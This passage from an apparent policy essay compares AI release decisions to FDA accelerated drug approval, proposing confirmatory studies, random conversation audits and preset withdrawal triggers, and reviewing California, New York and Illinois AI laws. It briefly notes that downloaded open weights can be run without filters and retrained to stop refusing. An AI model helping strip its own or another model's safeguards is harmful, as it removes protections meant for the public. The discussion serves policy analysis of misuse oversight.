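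What a refusal figure can justify also depends on the type of misuse. Refusals are reasonably likely to reduce harm from sexual images of real people, but no study of actual attacks will ever confirm that they reduce harm from biological weapons, so a release conditional on that confirmation could never meet its condition. Strict refusals are still sensible for biological weapons, but they shouldn't be the main reason for release. Better reasons would be evidence that the model gives attackers little extra help even when it answers, or an arrangement that gives only vetted users its most dangerous abilities.

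### Terms for a conditional release

A developer that wanted to borrow the FDA's bargain would need to accept four conditions.

Before validation, a developer would have to limit its claims to what it measured. Anthropic could say how much the claude.ai system prompt improved Fable 5.1's results on the harmful prompts it tested, but not that misuse had fallen in proportion. Drug companies with accelerated approvals may have to submit their promotional materials to the FDA in advance, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the promotion is misleading. An equivalent rule for AI would cover launch announcements as well as system cards, since far more people read the announcements.

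Before release, the developer would also need to name a confirmatory study, its main outcome and its completion date. This duty should apply to a type of safeguard and pass to each new model that relies on it, because a model's successor could arrive before the study is finished. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 by about two months, whereas cancer drugs took a median of 3.1 years to move from accelerated to full approval. The study should also begin early. Kemp and Prasad want regulators to accept surrogates only once the trials of real outcomes have finished recruiting. For AI, the practical reason to start early is that once a filter covers every customer, there are no unfiltered customers left for comparison.

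Random audits would check what happens between release and the end of the study. Schultzberg's simulation showed that a company can go badly wrong by examining only the changes that look doubtful, so some audits should cover safeguards with excellent scores. Auditors would also read a random sample of real conversations, including ones that no filter had flagged. If one conversation in 10,000 gives serious help to a misuser, a random sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such conversation, and a sample of about 30,000 has a 95% chance. Auditors could find more cases by sampling heavily from high-risk subjects, as long as they still sampled some conversations on every other subject. They would miss customers whose conversations the developer doesn't store, such as the users of the reseller platform that Anthropic banned.

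Finally, the developer would have to decide in advance what result would end the release. It might commit to act if the study shows that the safeguards remove less than half of the model's uplift, or if there is no result by the deadline. Without a deadline, a company could keep its product on sale by never finishing the study. If either condition is met, the developer should keep the safeguards but withdraw the access they were supposed to make acceptable, by disabling the dangerous ability, restricting it to vetted users or returning to an older model.

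The response to a disappointing result would also have to be faster than it was for Avastin. Genentech submitted its disappointing results in November 2009, and the FDA revoked the approval two years later. A developer may replace its models many times in two years. The developer could restrict access as soon as the result arrived and argue about the study afterward.

### What companies and states require

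Current practice includes parts of this arrangement. Anthropic's system cards, outside testing and misuse reports provide useful evidence, as do the evaluations that OpenAI considers before a release. But none of these commits the company to show, by a set date and with a stated consequence for failure, that refusals reduce harm. An AI company can also change its own policy, whereas a drug company can't change the law.

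Three US states have laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) notes that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

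These duties would help researchers study misuse, but they are much weaker than the FDA's powers over a drug. Incident reports cover only events the developer knows about, so they would miss a fraudster who was refused and then succeeded with another company's model. An audit could be more informative, depending on what the auditor examines. If a developer's framework promises only a high refusal rate, checking compliance will confirm that rate without measuring harm.

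The penalties also differ greatly. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Financial analysts estimated that losing the breast cancer approval could cost Genentech nearly $1 billion in sales.

### Models that nobody can recall

Conditional release depends on being able to withdraw the product. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, close accounts or switch the model off, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded. Users can run those copies without any filter and can retrain them to stop refusing, so the published refusal rate describes the model only as released.

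Withdrawal is imperfect in medicine too. Doctors could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer after the FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011, but the decision gave insurers a reason to stop paying for it. Genentech also controlled the drug's supply, which nobody can do with a model that people have already downloaded.

Developers therefore need the confirming evidence before they publish a model's weights, and it has to cover the model without its safeguards. The refusal rate hardly matters if the unguarded model's uplift is small, and a high rate is a poor reason to publish the weights if the uplift is large. A developer could first offer such a model only through its own service, where it can still correct mistakes, and publish the weights once the studies are finished. That would delay researchers and small companies who need their own copy, and the delay would be hardest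 to justify when equally capable weights are already public.
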